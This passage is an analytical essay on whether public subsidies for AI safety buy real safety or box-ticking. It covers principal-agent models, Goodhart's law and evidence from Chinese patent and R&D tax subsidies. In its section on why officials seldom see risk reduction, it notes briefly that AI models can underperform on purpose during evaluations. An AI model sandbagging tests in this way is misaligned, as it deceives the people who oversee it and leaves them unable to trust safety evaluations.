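# Do government subsidies for AI safety work buy real safety or box-ticking?

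## What a safety subsidy is meant to buy, and why recipients may serve the measure

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Companies do much of it, and charities fund some. Governments have begun to pay for it too. Britain gives grants to researchers, and several Chinese cities give cash to firms that complete a model filing. A model filing registers a public generative AI service with China's internet regulator and requires a safety assessment. A safety subsidy is public money, tax relief or credits that an organisation receives on condition that it does AI safety work or meets a safety requirement.

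An official has to decide whether a recipient has met the subsidy's condition, and the easiest things to check are countable outputs, which are results the official can tally without judging their quality, such as papers, patents, filings or tests run. An official can count a lab's safety papers in an afternoon, but finding out whether any of them made an AI system less dangerous could take years. A recipient who notices this may settle for box-ticking, which means meeting the formal condition of a payment without reducing risk.

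Governments have six main ways to pay:

- Grant: the government pays for a described piece of work, in advance or in instalments.
- Reward: the government pays a fixed sum after the recipient reaches a stated result, such as a completed filing.
- Tax relief: the organisation pays less tax if it declares spending of a certain kind or holds a certificate, as under InnoCom, China's programme of tax cuts for firms certified as high-technology enterprises.
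- Computing credit: the recipient gets time on powerful computers instead of money.
- Prize: the government names a problem and a sum, and pays whoever solves the problem.
- Purchase commitment: the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, for instance a testing tool that meets a published specification.

Any of these arrangements can also include a threshold or a repayment clause. A threshold is a cut-off at which the whole payment becomes due, so a tiny change in the measure near the cut-off can decide whether the recipient is paid. A repayment clause lets the funder recover money if a claim later proves false or the result does not hold.

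### Why a government would pay

A lab that finds a better way to stop a model from giving weapons advice bears the whole cost of finding it. Competitors can read the paper and copy the method, and the people who never suffer the accident send no money. Economists call such uncompensated benefits spillovers, and they expect firms to spend too little on anything that produces many of them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applied this standard argument to AI. Spillovers occur more often with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and basic research demands a large outlay before anyone knows whether it will work. Trout suspects that the combination leaves exploratory safety research undersupplied, calls such research essentially a public good and regards public grants as essential. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article also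 makes a case for compulsory insurance.)

The argument does not cover all safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes a product more useful as well as safer. Trout notes that firms have refined it extensively. A subsidy for more of it would probably pay firms for what they already do.

The case for subsidies rests on harms as well as on spillover benefits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. Someone whose likeness appears in a fake intimate image suffers a harm that the maker of the image generator does not. Competition also discourages investment, because a firm that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.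 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists competitive underinvestment in safety among the familiar mechanisms. But competition can also raise safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled everyday errors rather than catastrophes and found that rivalry among firms that build on a model generally raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise their industry's profit. The company supplying the model, however, may spend too little.

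The case for public money is strongest where the work is exploratory, where rivals can copy it freely, and where the accident it prevents would mostly hurt people outside the organization doing the work. Such work is hard to require by law, because a law has to describe what it requires and nobody can describe a scientific breakthrough in advance. Officials who could not have specified the research beforehand will also struggle to evaluate it afterwards.

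### Risk reduction, and why officials seldom see it

Risk reduction is the fall in expected harm from AI systems compared with what would have happened without the subsidy. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lab's system has a 2% chance each year of causing a billion-dollar accident, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. The lab takes a subsidy, does some work, and lowers the chance to 1.5%, which cuts the expected harm by $5 million a year. If the lab would have reached 1.6% with its own money, the subsidy bought only the last tenth of a percentage point, worth $1 million a year.

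Additionality is the part of the subsidised work that the recipient would not have done without the subsidy. In the example, it is the work behind that last tenth of a point.

The official sees none of the three percentages. Waiting for accidents does not help, because a 2% yearly chance means one accident every 50 years on average and a 1.5% chance means one every 67. No funding programme runs long enough to tell those apart. The 1.6% is the chance in a situation that never happened, so nobody will observe it.

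That leaves tests, but tests of AI systems are a weak substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so an official who paid by benchmark score would have missed the change. Models can also underperform on purpose during evaluations. A red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, may find nothing because the system is sound or because the testers had too little access.

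Developers know more than officials do about what data went into a model, which problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this information stays private. The same report finds limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, so an official who asks a lab for proof of lower risk may be asking for something the lab does not have either.

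*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a subsidy for warnings about dangerous capabilities. In the model, the subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to spur a rival to speed up, so danger can rise along with the number of warnings.

### Fraud, gaming, weak work and work that was coming anyway

If a city pays $50,000 for each published safety evaluation of an AI model and four labs each claim for five, the city's spreadsheet will show twenty evaluations and a bill of $1 million.

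Lab A committed fraud by making up results for tests it never ran. Lab B ran one decent evaluation and split it into five short reports, which the rules allow. Lab C worked hard and honestly on five evaluations of a hazard that hardly anyone faces, so the findings changed nothing. Lab D produced five excellent evaluations that it had already budgeted for and would have published without the city's money.

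Labs A and B both gamed the scheme. Gaming means raising the measure that triggers payment by means, legal or fraudulent, that do not serve its purpose. Lab C did not game the scheme, but it ticked the box, meeting the condition without reducing risk. Lab D produced five good evaluations and nobody lied, but the subsidy still bought no risk reduction because the lab would have done the evaluations anyway.

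People who complain about wasted subsidies tend to treat these cases as the same, but each calls for a different response. Inspectors and a repayment clause can deal with Lab A, but not with Lab B, which broke no rule. For Lab B, the city has to change what it counts. For Lab C, it needs an expert who can judge beforehand which questions deserve money. An expert reader wouldn't help with Lab D's claim, because the work is good. The city would have to find out what the lab had planned.

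Two other practices, relabelling and diversion, can occur in any of these cases. Relabelling is reporting existing spending under the subsidised heading, as when a company renames its customer-complaints team "safety research" and claims for the salaries. It may be legal or fraudulent, depending on how loosely the funder defined the heading. Diversion is spending a subsidy on something other than its stated purpose, such as using computing credits meant for safety tests to train a commercial model. It usually breaks the terms of the award.

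Fraud may not be the largest loss from a subsidy, because recipients can also serve the measure without doing anything that could be prosecuted. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Holmström (2016) described cheating in Atlanta after American schools came under pressure to raise test scores. An investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. But in Holmström's account, the wider argument over test-based pay is less about cheating than about honest teachers who teach to the test.

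### The distorted-incentive model

Economists use principal-agent models to study how to pay someone whose work can be only partly observed. A "principal" pays, an "agent" chooses what to do, and the payment depends on some measure of the result. In early versions, the agent had a single task and chose how hard to work at it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) extended the model to several tasks, where a bonus both makes people work harder and shifts their attention from one task to another.

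One of Holmström and Milgrom's examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, care or good advice, and without those the job is worth nothing. The example assumes that the builder takes some pleasure in the work and will put in a certain number of hours for a flat fee, dividing them as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, hours spent on care earn no bonus, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. Holmström and Milgrom proved that the best bonus in this setting is zero, even if the builder does not mind risk.

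George Baker, another economist, described a related problem in papers of 1992 and 2002, in which the official can measure something precisely but is measuring the wrong mix of things. Holmström illustrated it with the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers with steep sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The fake accounts raised measured sales and earned bonuses, but they brought the bank only about $2.6 million, against $185 million in penalties. Holmström also gave a safety example. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP had pushed its exploration arm hard for measurable results, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may have looked like a minimal risk.

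Baker's version suits safety subsidies better, because an official who counts papers usually counts them correctly. It also fits in a few lines of algebra. Let $a_1$ be a lab's effort on countable papers and $a_2$ its effort on work that reduces risk. The value to the public is

$$V = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2,$$

and the measure that triggers payment is

$$P = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2.$$

The weights $f$ describe what the public wants, and the weights $g$ describe what the official counts. Effort costs the lab $(a_1^2 + a_2^2)/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The official pays $b$ for every unit of $P$. The lab then chooses its efforts to maximise

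$$b(g_1a_1 + g_2a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1^2 + a_2^2),$$

and the best choice is $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$. The public's weights $f$ appear nowhere in the answer. The lab divides its effort exactly as the measure does, and the official's only control is how much effort there will be in total.

In an illustrative example, papers have a little public value and risk-reducing work has five times as much, so $f = (0.2, 1)$. The official's measure mostly counts papers and only slightly reflects risk-reducing work, so $g = (1, 0.1)$. If the official could dictate the lab's efforts, the best choice would be 0.2 on papers and 1 on risk-reducing work. That would produce a value of 1.04 at a cost of 0.52, for a net gain of 0.52, the most any scheme can achieve.

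When payment is based on the measure, the net gain is $b(f_1g_1 + f_2g_2) - b^2(g_1^2 + g_2^2)/2$, which here equals $0.3b - 0.505b^2$ and peaks at $b = 0.3/1.01$, or about 0.30.

| Scheme | Effort on papers | Effort on risk | Value | Cost of effort | Net gain | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal efforts | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Paper count, best rate (0.30) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 9% |
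| Paper count, rate of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.505 | −0.205 | a loss |
| Broader measure, best rate (0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 69% |

Even at the best rate, subsidizing the paper count yields about 9% of the attainable value, and two thirds of that comes from the papers themselves. A rate of 1 is worse than paying nothing, since the lab uses 0.505 of effort to produce 0.3 of value. The official would see only improvement, because the measure rises from 0.30 to 1.01 as the rate increases.

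The last row shows a measure that weights papers and risk-reducing work equally, $g = (1, 1)$. Although risk-reducing work deserves five times the weight, this measure still captures about 69%. The share equals the squared cosine of the angle between $g$ and $f$, so it depends only on how closely their proportions match, and a bigger budget cannot raise it.

A subsidy is somewhat worse for a government than the table suggests, because the table's net gain is value minus the cost of effort and leaves out the payment, which moves money from the treasury to the lab. An employer can get that money back by offering a lower basic salary, but governments can rarely charge labs a fee to enter a subsidy scheme. At the best rate for the paper count, the official pays 0.089 for work worth 0.089, and the lab keeps the whole gain. An official who wanted the most value per year after payments would halve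 the rate to about 0.15 and keep a gain of 0.022, some 4% of what is attainable.

### What the model leaves out

The lab in the model cares only about money, but many people who work on AI safety also care about safety. Holmström and Milgrom made a similar assumption about teachers, who teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it. Adding this concern to the model changes the results substantially. Suppose a lab gives public value half the weight that the public does. With no bonus, it puts 0.1 into papers and 0.5 into risk-reducing work, for a net gain of 0.39, or 75% of what is attainable. The best possible bonus on the paper count raises that to 77%. In that case, choosing whom to fund matters far more than choosing the bonus rate.

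Chaigneau (2026) similarly concludes that companies do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the company measures poorly. A government would have trouble applying this because every applicant for safety money will claim to care about safety. A lab that truly cares might also do the work without a grant, so funding it may add something only if the lab is short of money.

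The model is also too favorable to the subsidy because it assumes that a lab can write more papers without doing less of anything else. A real lab has a fixed number of researchers this year, so the hours they spend on papers are taken from other work, which is closer to the builder's situation. If a lab would have worked on risk anyway, a bonus for papers can reduce the work that matters, which is worse than wasting money while leaving that work unchanged.

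Concern for reputation can restrain a recipient. Wells Fargo's biggest loss, by far, was the damage to its reputation. But the managers who opened the fake accounts had daily targets to meet, and protecting the bank's reputation was someone else's responsibility. Similarly, a lab director may well resist gaming a subsidy's measure when the person filling in the claim form does not. Reputation can also encourage gaming, since many researchers earn theirs by publishing papers.

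The official in the model also never learns. A real funder can look at last year's results and change the measure, and adding a second measure helps a good deal. Holmström's "informativeness principle" holds that an extra signal is worth using whenever it adds information about what the agent did, however noisy it is. If the official in the example had both the paper count and the broader measure, they could bring about the ideal efforts by paying about 1.09 for each unit of the broader measure and deducting 0.89 for each unit of the paper count. A ministry is unlikely to fine labs for publishing, but the calculation shows how little reward a pure paper count deserves once a better measure exists. Labs also learn, and if a funder raises its target after every good year, a sensible lab will save some of its results for the next one.

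Finally, payment per unit is constant in the model, so recipients have no reason to delay work from one period to the next. Holmström described a salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target. If the salesperson is far short of the target near the month's end, or has already passed it, they push deals into the next month. Subsidies with a threshold create the same incentive, which adds to the distortion shown in the table.

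### Goodhart's law

Much of this may sound like Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control.

The model reproduces the effect. When nobody pays for papers, the lab that gives public value half the public's weight scores 0.15 on the paper measure and produces work with a value of 0.52, or about 3.5 units of value per unit of score. An official looks at this record, concludes that papers are an excellent guide to safety, and offers to pay for them at a rate of 1. The score rises to 1.16. At the old ratio the public would get about 4 units of value, but it gets 0.82, and the effort costs 0.785.

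Goodhart's law is a general warning about measures, but the model lets an official estimate how much of the gain a particular measure captures. It also allows for measures that still work as targets. If the proportions in $g$ matched those in $f$, the lab could pursue the measure as hard as it liked and the public would get what it paid for. Many measures could fall between that case and the paper count, and one that captures 69% of the gain is worth paying for even though labs will bend their work towards it.

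## Paying per unit: patent subsidies in China

From 1999, Chinese local governments paid for patents by the unit, much as the imaginary city in the last section paid for safety evaluations. The payments ran for more than twenty years across nearly the whole country. Provinces started in different years and tied payment to different events, so economists could compare them. Patents also leave records that papers on AI safety don't. An examiner accepts or refuses each application for the more serious kind of patent, and the owner then pays a yearly fee to keep the patent in force, so anyone can look up later whether the owner still thought it worth the money.

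China has three kinds of patent. An invention patent covers a new technical solution, and an examiner checks whether it is new. Utility models (a new shape or structure for a practical object) and design patents (a new appearance) need only a check of the paperwork. Long and Wang (2014), in *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications*, studied about 4.25 million applications that Chinese residents filed between 1985 and 2010. About 99% of the utility model and design applications succeeded, compared with 36% of the invention applications, some of which were still pending.

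### What a filing cost and what cities paid

An applicant for an invention patent has up to three years after filing to request an examination. Dang and Motohashi (2013), in an early draft of *Patent statistics*, collected the official fees and each province's subsidy rules, telephoning local officials where documents were unclear. Shanghai began paying subsidies in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had a scheme by 2007. A province could refund the filing fee, refund the examination fee or pay a reward for a granted patent, and many did more than one. Applicants kept their refunds even if their applications failed.

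*Could government lead the way?* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2021) describes Beijing's subsidy schedule, which the table below compares with the costs that Dang and Motohashi give. From 2007 to 2010 the city paid a bonus to anyone who filed more than 100 invention applications in a year. The last column assumes that the bonus came on top of the ordinary refunds.

| Stage | Cost to the applicant (yuan) | Ordinary refund | Refund plus bonus |
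|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 950, plus about 3,000 for a patent attorney | 950 | 1,950 |
| Examination | 2,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Grant | 255 to register, plus about 1,200 for the first renewal | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | about 7,900 | 2,150 | 4,650 |

An ordinary applicant got back a little over a quarter of the cost. A large filer that wrote its applications in-house, without an attorney, got back nearly all of its official fees. If the 1,000 yuan bonus applied to every application in the year, as the wording suggests, a firm that had already filed 100 could cross the threshold and collect 101,000 yuan by filing one more.

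Lin and colleagues conclude from rules like these that no applicant could have made a profit. That seems right for Beijing and for Shanghai, where they report an 80% refund, but it does not hold everywhere. Rewards for a granted patent ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet, where the reward was nearly twice the full cost of getting a patent, not counting the cost of the invention itself.

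Local officials had their own reasons to be generous with patent subsidies. According to *Haste Makes Waste*, a working paper on innovation subsidies, central and local governments set targets for patent numbers in their five-year plans from the mid-2000s. In 2008 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national strategy that set a target for China's rank in yearly invention patents granted to domestic applicants, according to Mondaq's *Ending Patent Subsidies in China*. Applicants were paid for each patent, and the officials who paid them answered to superiors for the total.

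An annual target also gives officials a reason to change when applications are filed, as Holmström's salesperson shifted deals from one month to another to suit a bonus. Only applications filed by 31 December count towards the year's total, so an official who is short of the target in the autumn will press local firms to file early. The main studies of the subsidies use yearly totals, which would not show a December rush.

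### Moving the trigger

Which firms apply for patents depends on whether a city pays the subsidy on filing or on grant. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an application costs 8,000 yuan whether or not it is granted. One firm has a routine variation on an existing product, which has an 80% chance of a grant and would be worth 8,000 yuan if granted. Another has a speculative idea with a 20% chance and a value of 32,000 yuan. Each application is worth 6,400 yuan on average, so without a subsidy neither firm files.

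If the city refunds 2,000 yuan on filing, both firms file, and the speculative firm's application fails four times out of five. If the city instead pays 2,500 yuan on grant, the routine firm can expect 2,000 yuan on average and files, while the speculative firm can expect only 500 and stays out. The refund attracts applications that will probably fail, while the reward on grant attracts near-certain patents of little value. The reward also gives every applicant a reason to make the grant more certain, and the easiest way is to claim less. A claim to any cup with an insulated handle may cover something that already exists. A claim to a ceramic cup with a hollow ribbed handle of a stated thickness probably won't, but a competitor can avoid it by changing the thickness.

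Dang and Motohashi tested this on 592,547 invention applications that domestic applicants filed between 1998 and 2008. They measured each patent's breadth by counting the nouns in its main claim, since each extra noun tends to add a restriction. Full refunds of the filing fee were associated with a lower chance of a grant, and rewards of 2,000 yuan or more on grant were associated with a higher one. Their estimates imply that an application with a 50% chance of a grant would drop to about 40% with the refund and rise to about 61% with the reward. For businesses alone, the refund was associated with a larger drop, from 50% to roughly 32%.

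Refunding the examination fee raised the share of applications that ended in a grant, mainly because more applicants went ahead with an examination. But the fee had been useful, because applicants who have doubts about an invention will usually drop it rather than pay 2,500 yuan, and a refund removes that incentive.

Rewards on grant also went with narrower claims, as the cup example would predict. The effect was small, about 5% more nouns, or one or two extra in a claim of thirty. Among 60,244 applications from firms, with the dozen largest applicants left out, it shrank to about 2% and was barely statistically significant. Universities and individuals seem to have been more willing to trade breadth for a grant. Dang and Motohashi suggest that firms narrowed their claims less because a company selling a product needs a broad patent to keep imitators off, whereas a university often has no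 product to protect.

Zhejiang in 2006 and Hunan in 2007 learned from experience, dropped their refunds and began paying only when a patent was granted. Hopeless applications now earned nothing, but applicants gamed the new rule with patents that were easy to obtain and of little use. Both kinds of payment still partly worked, and paying on grant is probably better, since the province at least gets a patent that an examiner has passed.

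The number of patents rose under either arrangement. In the published version, Dang and Motohashi (2015) matched patent records with a government survey of industrial firms and found that the subsidies had raised the patent counts of large and medium-sized enterprises by more than 30%. A pre-publication draft by Dang and Motohashi sets out the method. For firm $i$ in year $t$ they estimated

$$\log P_{i,t} = \alpha \log R_{i,t-1} + \beta S_{i,t} + \gamma X_{i,t} + \text{constant},$$

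where $P$ is the number of patents, $R$ is the previous year's research spending, $S$ is the subsidy on offer and $X$ covers other things such as the size of the firm. They then used the estimates to predict what a group of firms would have filed with $S$ set to zero.

The equation controls for research spending, so it estimates the increase in patents for a given amount of research. Firms patented more of what they already had, or split it into more patents. The subsidy may also have led them to do more research, which the equation would miss, but a refund of a few thousand yuan is unlikely to pay for much. In the draft, granted patents also rose slightly more than applications, although one would expect examiners to reject the weak filings. Counting grants instead of applications would therefore not have given officials a more accurate measure.

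Firms can also game subsidies by filing easier kinds of patent. Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Types of Patents and Driving Forces behind the Patent Growth in China*, studied manufacturing firms from 2001 to 2007 and found that subsidies raised only the number of design patents, the kind whose applications almost never fail. They argue that fees are small compared with what a good invention can earn, so refunding them mainly affects decisions about patents worth little. Dang and Motohashi, however, found an effect on invention patents. The results may differ because Chen and Zhang recorded only whether a province paid a subsidy, so a token refund counted the same as a generous reward.

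### Officials who can count but cannot judge

These local schemes paid small sums. From 2008 a patent could be worth far more, because the InnoCom program tied certification to the number of patents and similar rights a firm owned. Certified firms pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. Shang-Jin Wei, an economist at Columbia University, and three co-authors obtained the scores officials in one large city gave InnoCom applicants.

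*Losses from Trade*, an early draft by Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022), describes the scoring. A firm needed 70 points out of 100. Up to 30 came from intellectual property, and the rest from research management, commercial use of technology and growth. One invention patent, or six utility models or designs, earned the top grade for intellectual property, and additional patents did not raise it. The patents had to be less than three years old, but those a firm had bought counted the same as those for its own inventions.

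In a talk on *Mild Government Failure*, Wei (2023) reported that firms with six patents were about 32 percentage points more likely to get the tax cut than firms with none, and firms with more than six were about 35 points more likely. A firm's score did not detectably depend on how often later patents cited its patents, the rate at which it renewed them, or the share it had invented itself. The officials were following their rules and were not corrupt, but they could count patents and could not judge their quality. Wei calls this a mild form of government failure to distinguish it from bribery or incompetence.

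Firms that owned fewer than six patents before the reform had the most to gain from reaching the threshold. Those that already had six show roughly what would have happened anyway, since a few more patents would have gained them little. Compared with them, the firms below six added about 1.8 more new patents each. Their renewal rate fell by 13 percentage points more, and the share of their patents that they had bought rose by 13 points more. Agents advertised that they would prepare a firm's application and find it the patents it lacked.

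Wei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in the final version of *Mild Government Failure*, estimate that the programme returned −19.7%. They built a model of firms that choose how many good and bad patents to make, buy and sell, and fitted it to the city's data. Their return is

$$\frac{\Delta V - 1.2\,S}{S},$$

where $S$ is the subsidy and $\Delta V$ is the rise in the value of all firms, counting the subsidy they receive. The 1.2 is there because collecting a yuan of tax is assumed to cost the economy a further 0.2 yuan. In the model $S$ is 8.65 and $\Delta V$ is 8.68, so the sum comes to (8.68 − 10.38)/8.65.

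For every 100 yuan that the state handed over, firms gained about 100.3 yuan, of which 100 was the subsidy itself, so the programme created almost no new value. The loss of nearly 20 yuan is the assumed cost of collecting the tax, and it would be smaller if taxes cost less than this to raise. Worthless patents wasted only a little over 1 yuan in every 100. The larger loss is the innovation that the money could have bought. Wei and colleagues calculate that if officials had been able to recognise good patents and had paid only for those, the return would have been 7.8%, with each 100 yuan producing about 28 yuan of new value before the cost of the tax.

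In the model, the trade in patents accounts for about half the damage, and without it the return is −10.1%. Trade harms the programme because firms that could never qualify for the tax cut make poor patents to sell to firms that can, and because good patents pass from owners who would use them to buyers who only need to raise their patent count. The firms that could never qualify spend very little on making poor patents in the model, so most of the harm presumably comes from good patents going to the wrong owners and from firms buying patents when they might have invented. A worthless patent sells for about 3,000 yuan in the model, only because officials count it. According to the 2022 draft, the tax cut saved each firm an average of about 620,000 yuan a year.

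Wei tried counting only patents that a firm invented itself, in a version of the model where firms can also pass themselves off as eligible and the return starts lower, at −26.1%. The change raised the return to −7%, but total spending on worthless patents rose by more than a quarter because firms that could no longer buy them made their own.

These findings come from one city and a model that assumes low-quality patents are worth nothing. The evidence on officials' scores and the behaviour around the threshold is solid, but the −19.7% depends on assumptions about spillovers and taxes that other economists might set differently. In a separate model, from the slides for *Haste Makes Waste*, China's quantity-based innovation subsidies as a whole lower yearly productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points and welfare by 3.31%, mainly because they damage quality. Combining a subsidy for education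 with one for skilled labour does much better in that model, and in effect pays for the people who do research without counting their output.

### The evidence that refunds helped

Lin and colleagues judged the local schemes more favourably. They compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 as each introduced its subsidy, controlling for research spending, foreign investment, fixed differences between provinces and nationwide changes from year to year. Patent numbers rose, as did three measures of what they call technological quality (citations by later patents, the number of claims and the number of inventors). The effects took at least five years to settle. The researchers attribute the gains to partial refunds, which leave applicants with a real stake, and to many provinces' preference for firms with a record of innovation.

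Lin and colleagues measured patent quality by each province's total citations, claims and inventors per year. If a subsidy makes a province file twice as many patents that are no better than before, its total number of claims doubles, so some of the measured rise in quality is just the rise in quantity. The inventor count has another weakness, which they partly concede when they note that applicants can fairly easily add inventors in response to a subsidy.

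The other two measures are the share of applications that applicants withdrew and the share of patents that owners kept for at least five years. Both are rates, so a larger number of patents does not push them up. The subsidies had no significant effect on either. In principle, I would trust these measures most, because few provinces paid the yearly renewal fees and owners who renewed were mostly spending their own money.

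The lack of an effect on the renewal rate is evidence in the subsidies' favour. If they had added 30% more patents and owners had let all the extra ones lapse, the renewal rate would have fallen by almost a quarter, and a comparison of thirty provinces over sixteen years would probably have detected that. The refunds seem to have brought in more patents of roughly the usual quality, without raising that quality.

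Long and Wang (2019), in *China's patent promotion policies and its quality implications*, used the same two rates and reached the opposite conclusion, that promotion policies lowered average quality on both. The evidence in their 2014 draft is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The withdrawal rate for firms rose by about 2 percentage points after a policy began, which only just meets the loosest usual standard of statistical significance, and the rate for other applicants did not change. The share of patents that owners kept for more than three years was 42% without a policy and 35% with one, but that comparison covers only patents that had lapsed by 2010. Most of the policies were recent, and a patent filed in 2006 could enter the sample only if it lapsed early, so part of the fall comes from the way the sample was built. Their survival analysis of individual patents is a better test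 because it can include patents still in force.

The two teams also define subsidies differently. Long and Wang counted provincial regulations that promised patent holders money or tax relief, and found them in nine provinces by 2011. They counted Beijing as subsidizing patents only from 2005 and Tianjin only from 2011, although both had been refunding fees since 2000. Their comparison group therefore includes provinces that were already paying, which makes the result harder to interpret. Long and Wang also included utility models and designs, where poor filings are approved most easily, while Lin and colleagues looked only at inventions.

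Neither study captures much of InnoCom's effect. The reform came in 2008, near the end of the data, and applied to the whole country at once, so comparing provinces within the same year cancels most of it out. Lin and colleagues studied partial refunds of small fees, while Wei and colleagues studied a tax cut worth hundreds of thousands of yuan that depended on having a sixth patent. Both findings can be right, because a payment below cost attracts only people who already had some interest in the patent, while one far above cost also attracts people who had none.

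Lin and colleagues also compared the kinds of subsidy and found that only schemes aimed at firms with a strong record had a lasting effect on every measure. Growth in the number of repeat applicants, not newcomers, accounted for most of the gains. Since the measures are totals, this is partly because frequent filers file a lot. The findings still fit the earlier calculation, in which choosing a lab that cares about the result mattered far more than choosing the bonus rate.

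### Ending the payments

China tried to police patent filings before it stopped subsidizing them. Its patent office kept a list of "abnormal" applications and expanded it in 2017, according to IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity*. The new entries covered applications that swapped one material for another, applications with invented data, computer-generated designs, and helping someone else file any of these. Inventing data is fraud under any rule, but swapping materials had been an ordinary way to turn one idea into several patents, so the office had to ban it explicitly. Such a list always lags behind applicants, because the office adds entries only after they find new tactics.

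In 2021 the patent office ordered local governments to end the subsidies by 2025, which removed the reason to file for a refund or a reward. The order's effect on quality is hard to judge yet. Lin and colleagues found no harm when they measured quality by the five-year renewal rate, but that rate does not exist yet for patents filed after the order, because a patent filed in 2022 does not reach its fifth year until 2027. A fall in applications would show that people had been filing for the money, but not whether the remaining patents were any better.

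Local cash subsidies were also the smaller part of the reward for patenting. Taorui Guan, a legal scholar writing in 2025, describes a system that still ties subsidies, tax measures, government purchasing and regulatory advantages to patents. A firm that loses a refund of 2,150 yuan has less reason to file a weak application, but it will pay the fee itself if the application helps it get a tax cut of several hundred thousand yuan a year.

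## Paying for declared spending: research subsidies in China

The tax cut that led firms to buy patents also depends on how much each firm reports spending on research. China has paid for research through direct grants too, and in both cases officials rely heavily on the firm's own accounts. A firm can abuse these subsidies by relabelling existing costs as research before the state pays, or by spending a grant on something else afterwards. Money goes missing only in the second case.

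### What one more million yuan is worth

To qualify for InnoCom, firms must spend a minimum share of their sales on research. The minimum is 5% for firms with yearly sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 million and 200 million, and 3% above that (Henan province's certification office, 2021). Officials divide a firm's total research spending over the last three years by its total sales over the same period. According to Fujian province's science department (2026), the 2016 rules still apply to the 2026 round, and certificates from 2023 run until 2026. A firm that qualifies once therefore pays lower tax for about three years.

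A hypothetical firm has annual sales of 100 million yuan, profit of 20 million and research spending of 3 million, all steady from year to year. It spends 3% of its sales on research and needs 4% to qualify for a certificate. Without the certificate it pays tax at 25%, or 5 million yuan, and with it 15%, or 3 million, so reporting an extra one million yuan of research a year saves 2 million a year. Over the three years that officials examine, the firm has to report an extra 3 million yuan, and the certificate then saves it 6 million. The table compares two ways of reporting the extra million. It leaves out China's separate tax deduction for research and assumes that the research discovers nothing.

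| Million yuan a year | No change | Real research | Relabelled office costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Profit before tax | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Tax | 5 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Profit after tax | 15 | 16.15 | 17 |

A firm profits even from useless research, because the tax cut is worth more than the research costs. It gains 0.85 million yuan a year more by relabelling other spending as research, unless it is caught.

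The threshold's effect depends on how much a firm already spends on research. This firm would be willing to waste up to about 2.35 million yuan a year on research to get the certificate. If it spent only 1 million yuan on research, it would need to spend another 3 million to qualify, which the tax cut alone would not justify. It could still relabel 3 million yuan of office costs as research, if it had them. A firm that already spends 4% on research gets the tax cut without changing anything, and the programme gives it no reason to spend more.

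### Bunching at the threshold

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Only about 8% reported any research. Large numbers of firms reported ratios of research to sales at or just above 3%, 4% and 6%, the three thresholds at the time, a pattern economists call bunching. If firms had ignored the thresholds, the number of firms would have fallen smoothly as the ratio rose. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium-sized firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%.

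Firms might bunch at those ratios for some other reason, but the 2008 reform makes that unlikely. Until then, a single 5% threshold applied to all firms, and firms bunched only there. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before the reform and did not bunch at all, but after they lost those rates, they bunched at 3%.

To estimate how much the programme raised reported research, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from the threshold and used it to predict how many firms would have reported each ratio without the tax cut. In 2011, among firms within reach of the threshold, average reported research was higher than predicted by 10% for small firms, 17% for medium-sized firms and 25% for large ones. About half of the large firms within reach stayed below the threshold, as did four fifths of the small ones. Some presumably could not meet the other conditions,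 which included getting 60% of sales from high-technology products and having a workforce that was 30% college graduates.

### How much of it was relabelling

Chinese accounting standards put research spending under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. Chen and colleagues subtracted the research spending and examined the rest. A firm that crosses the threshold by hiring engineers should have about the same other administrative costs as before, while one that crosses it by relabeling an office manager's salary as research should see those costs fall by as much as its reported research spending rises.

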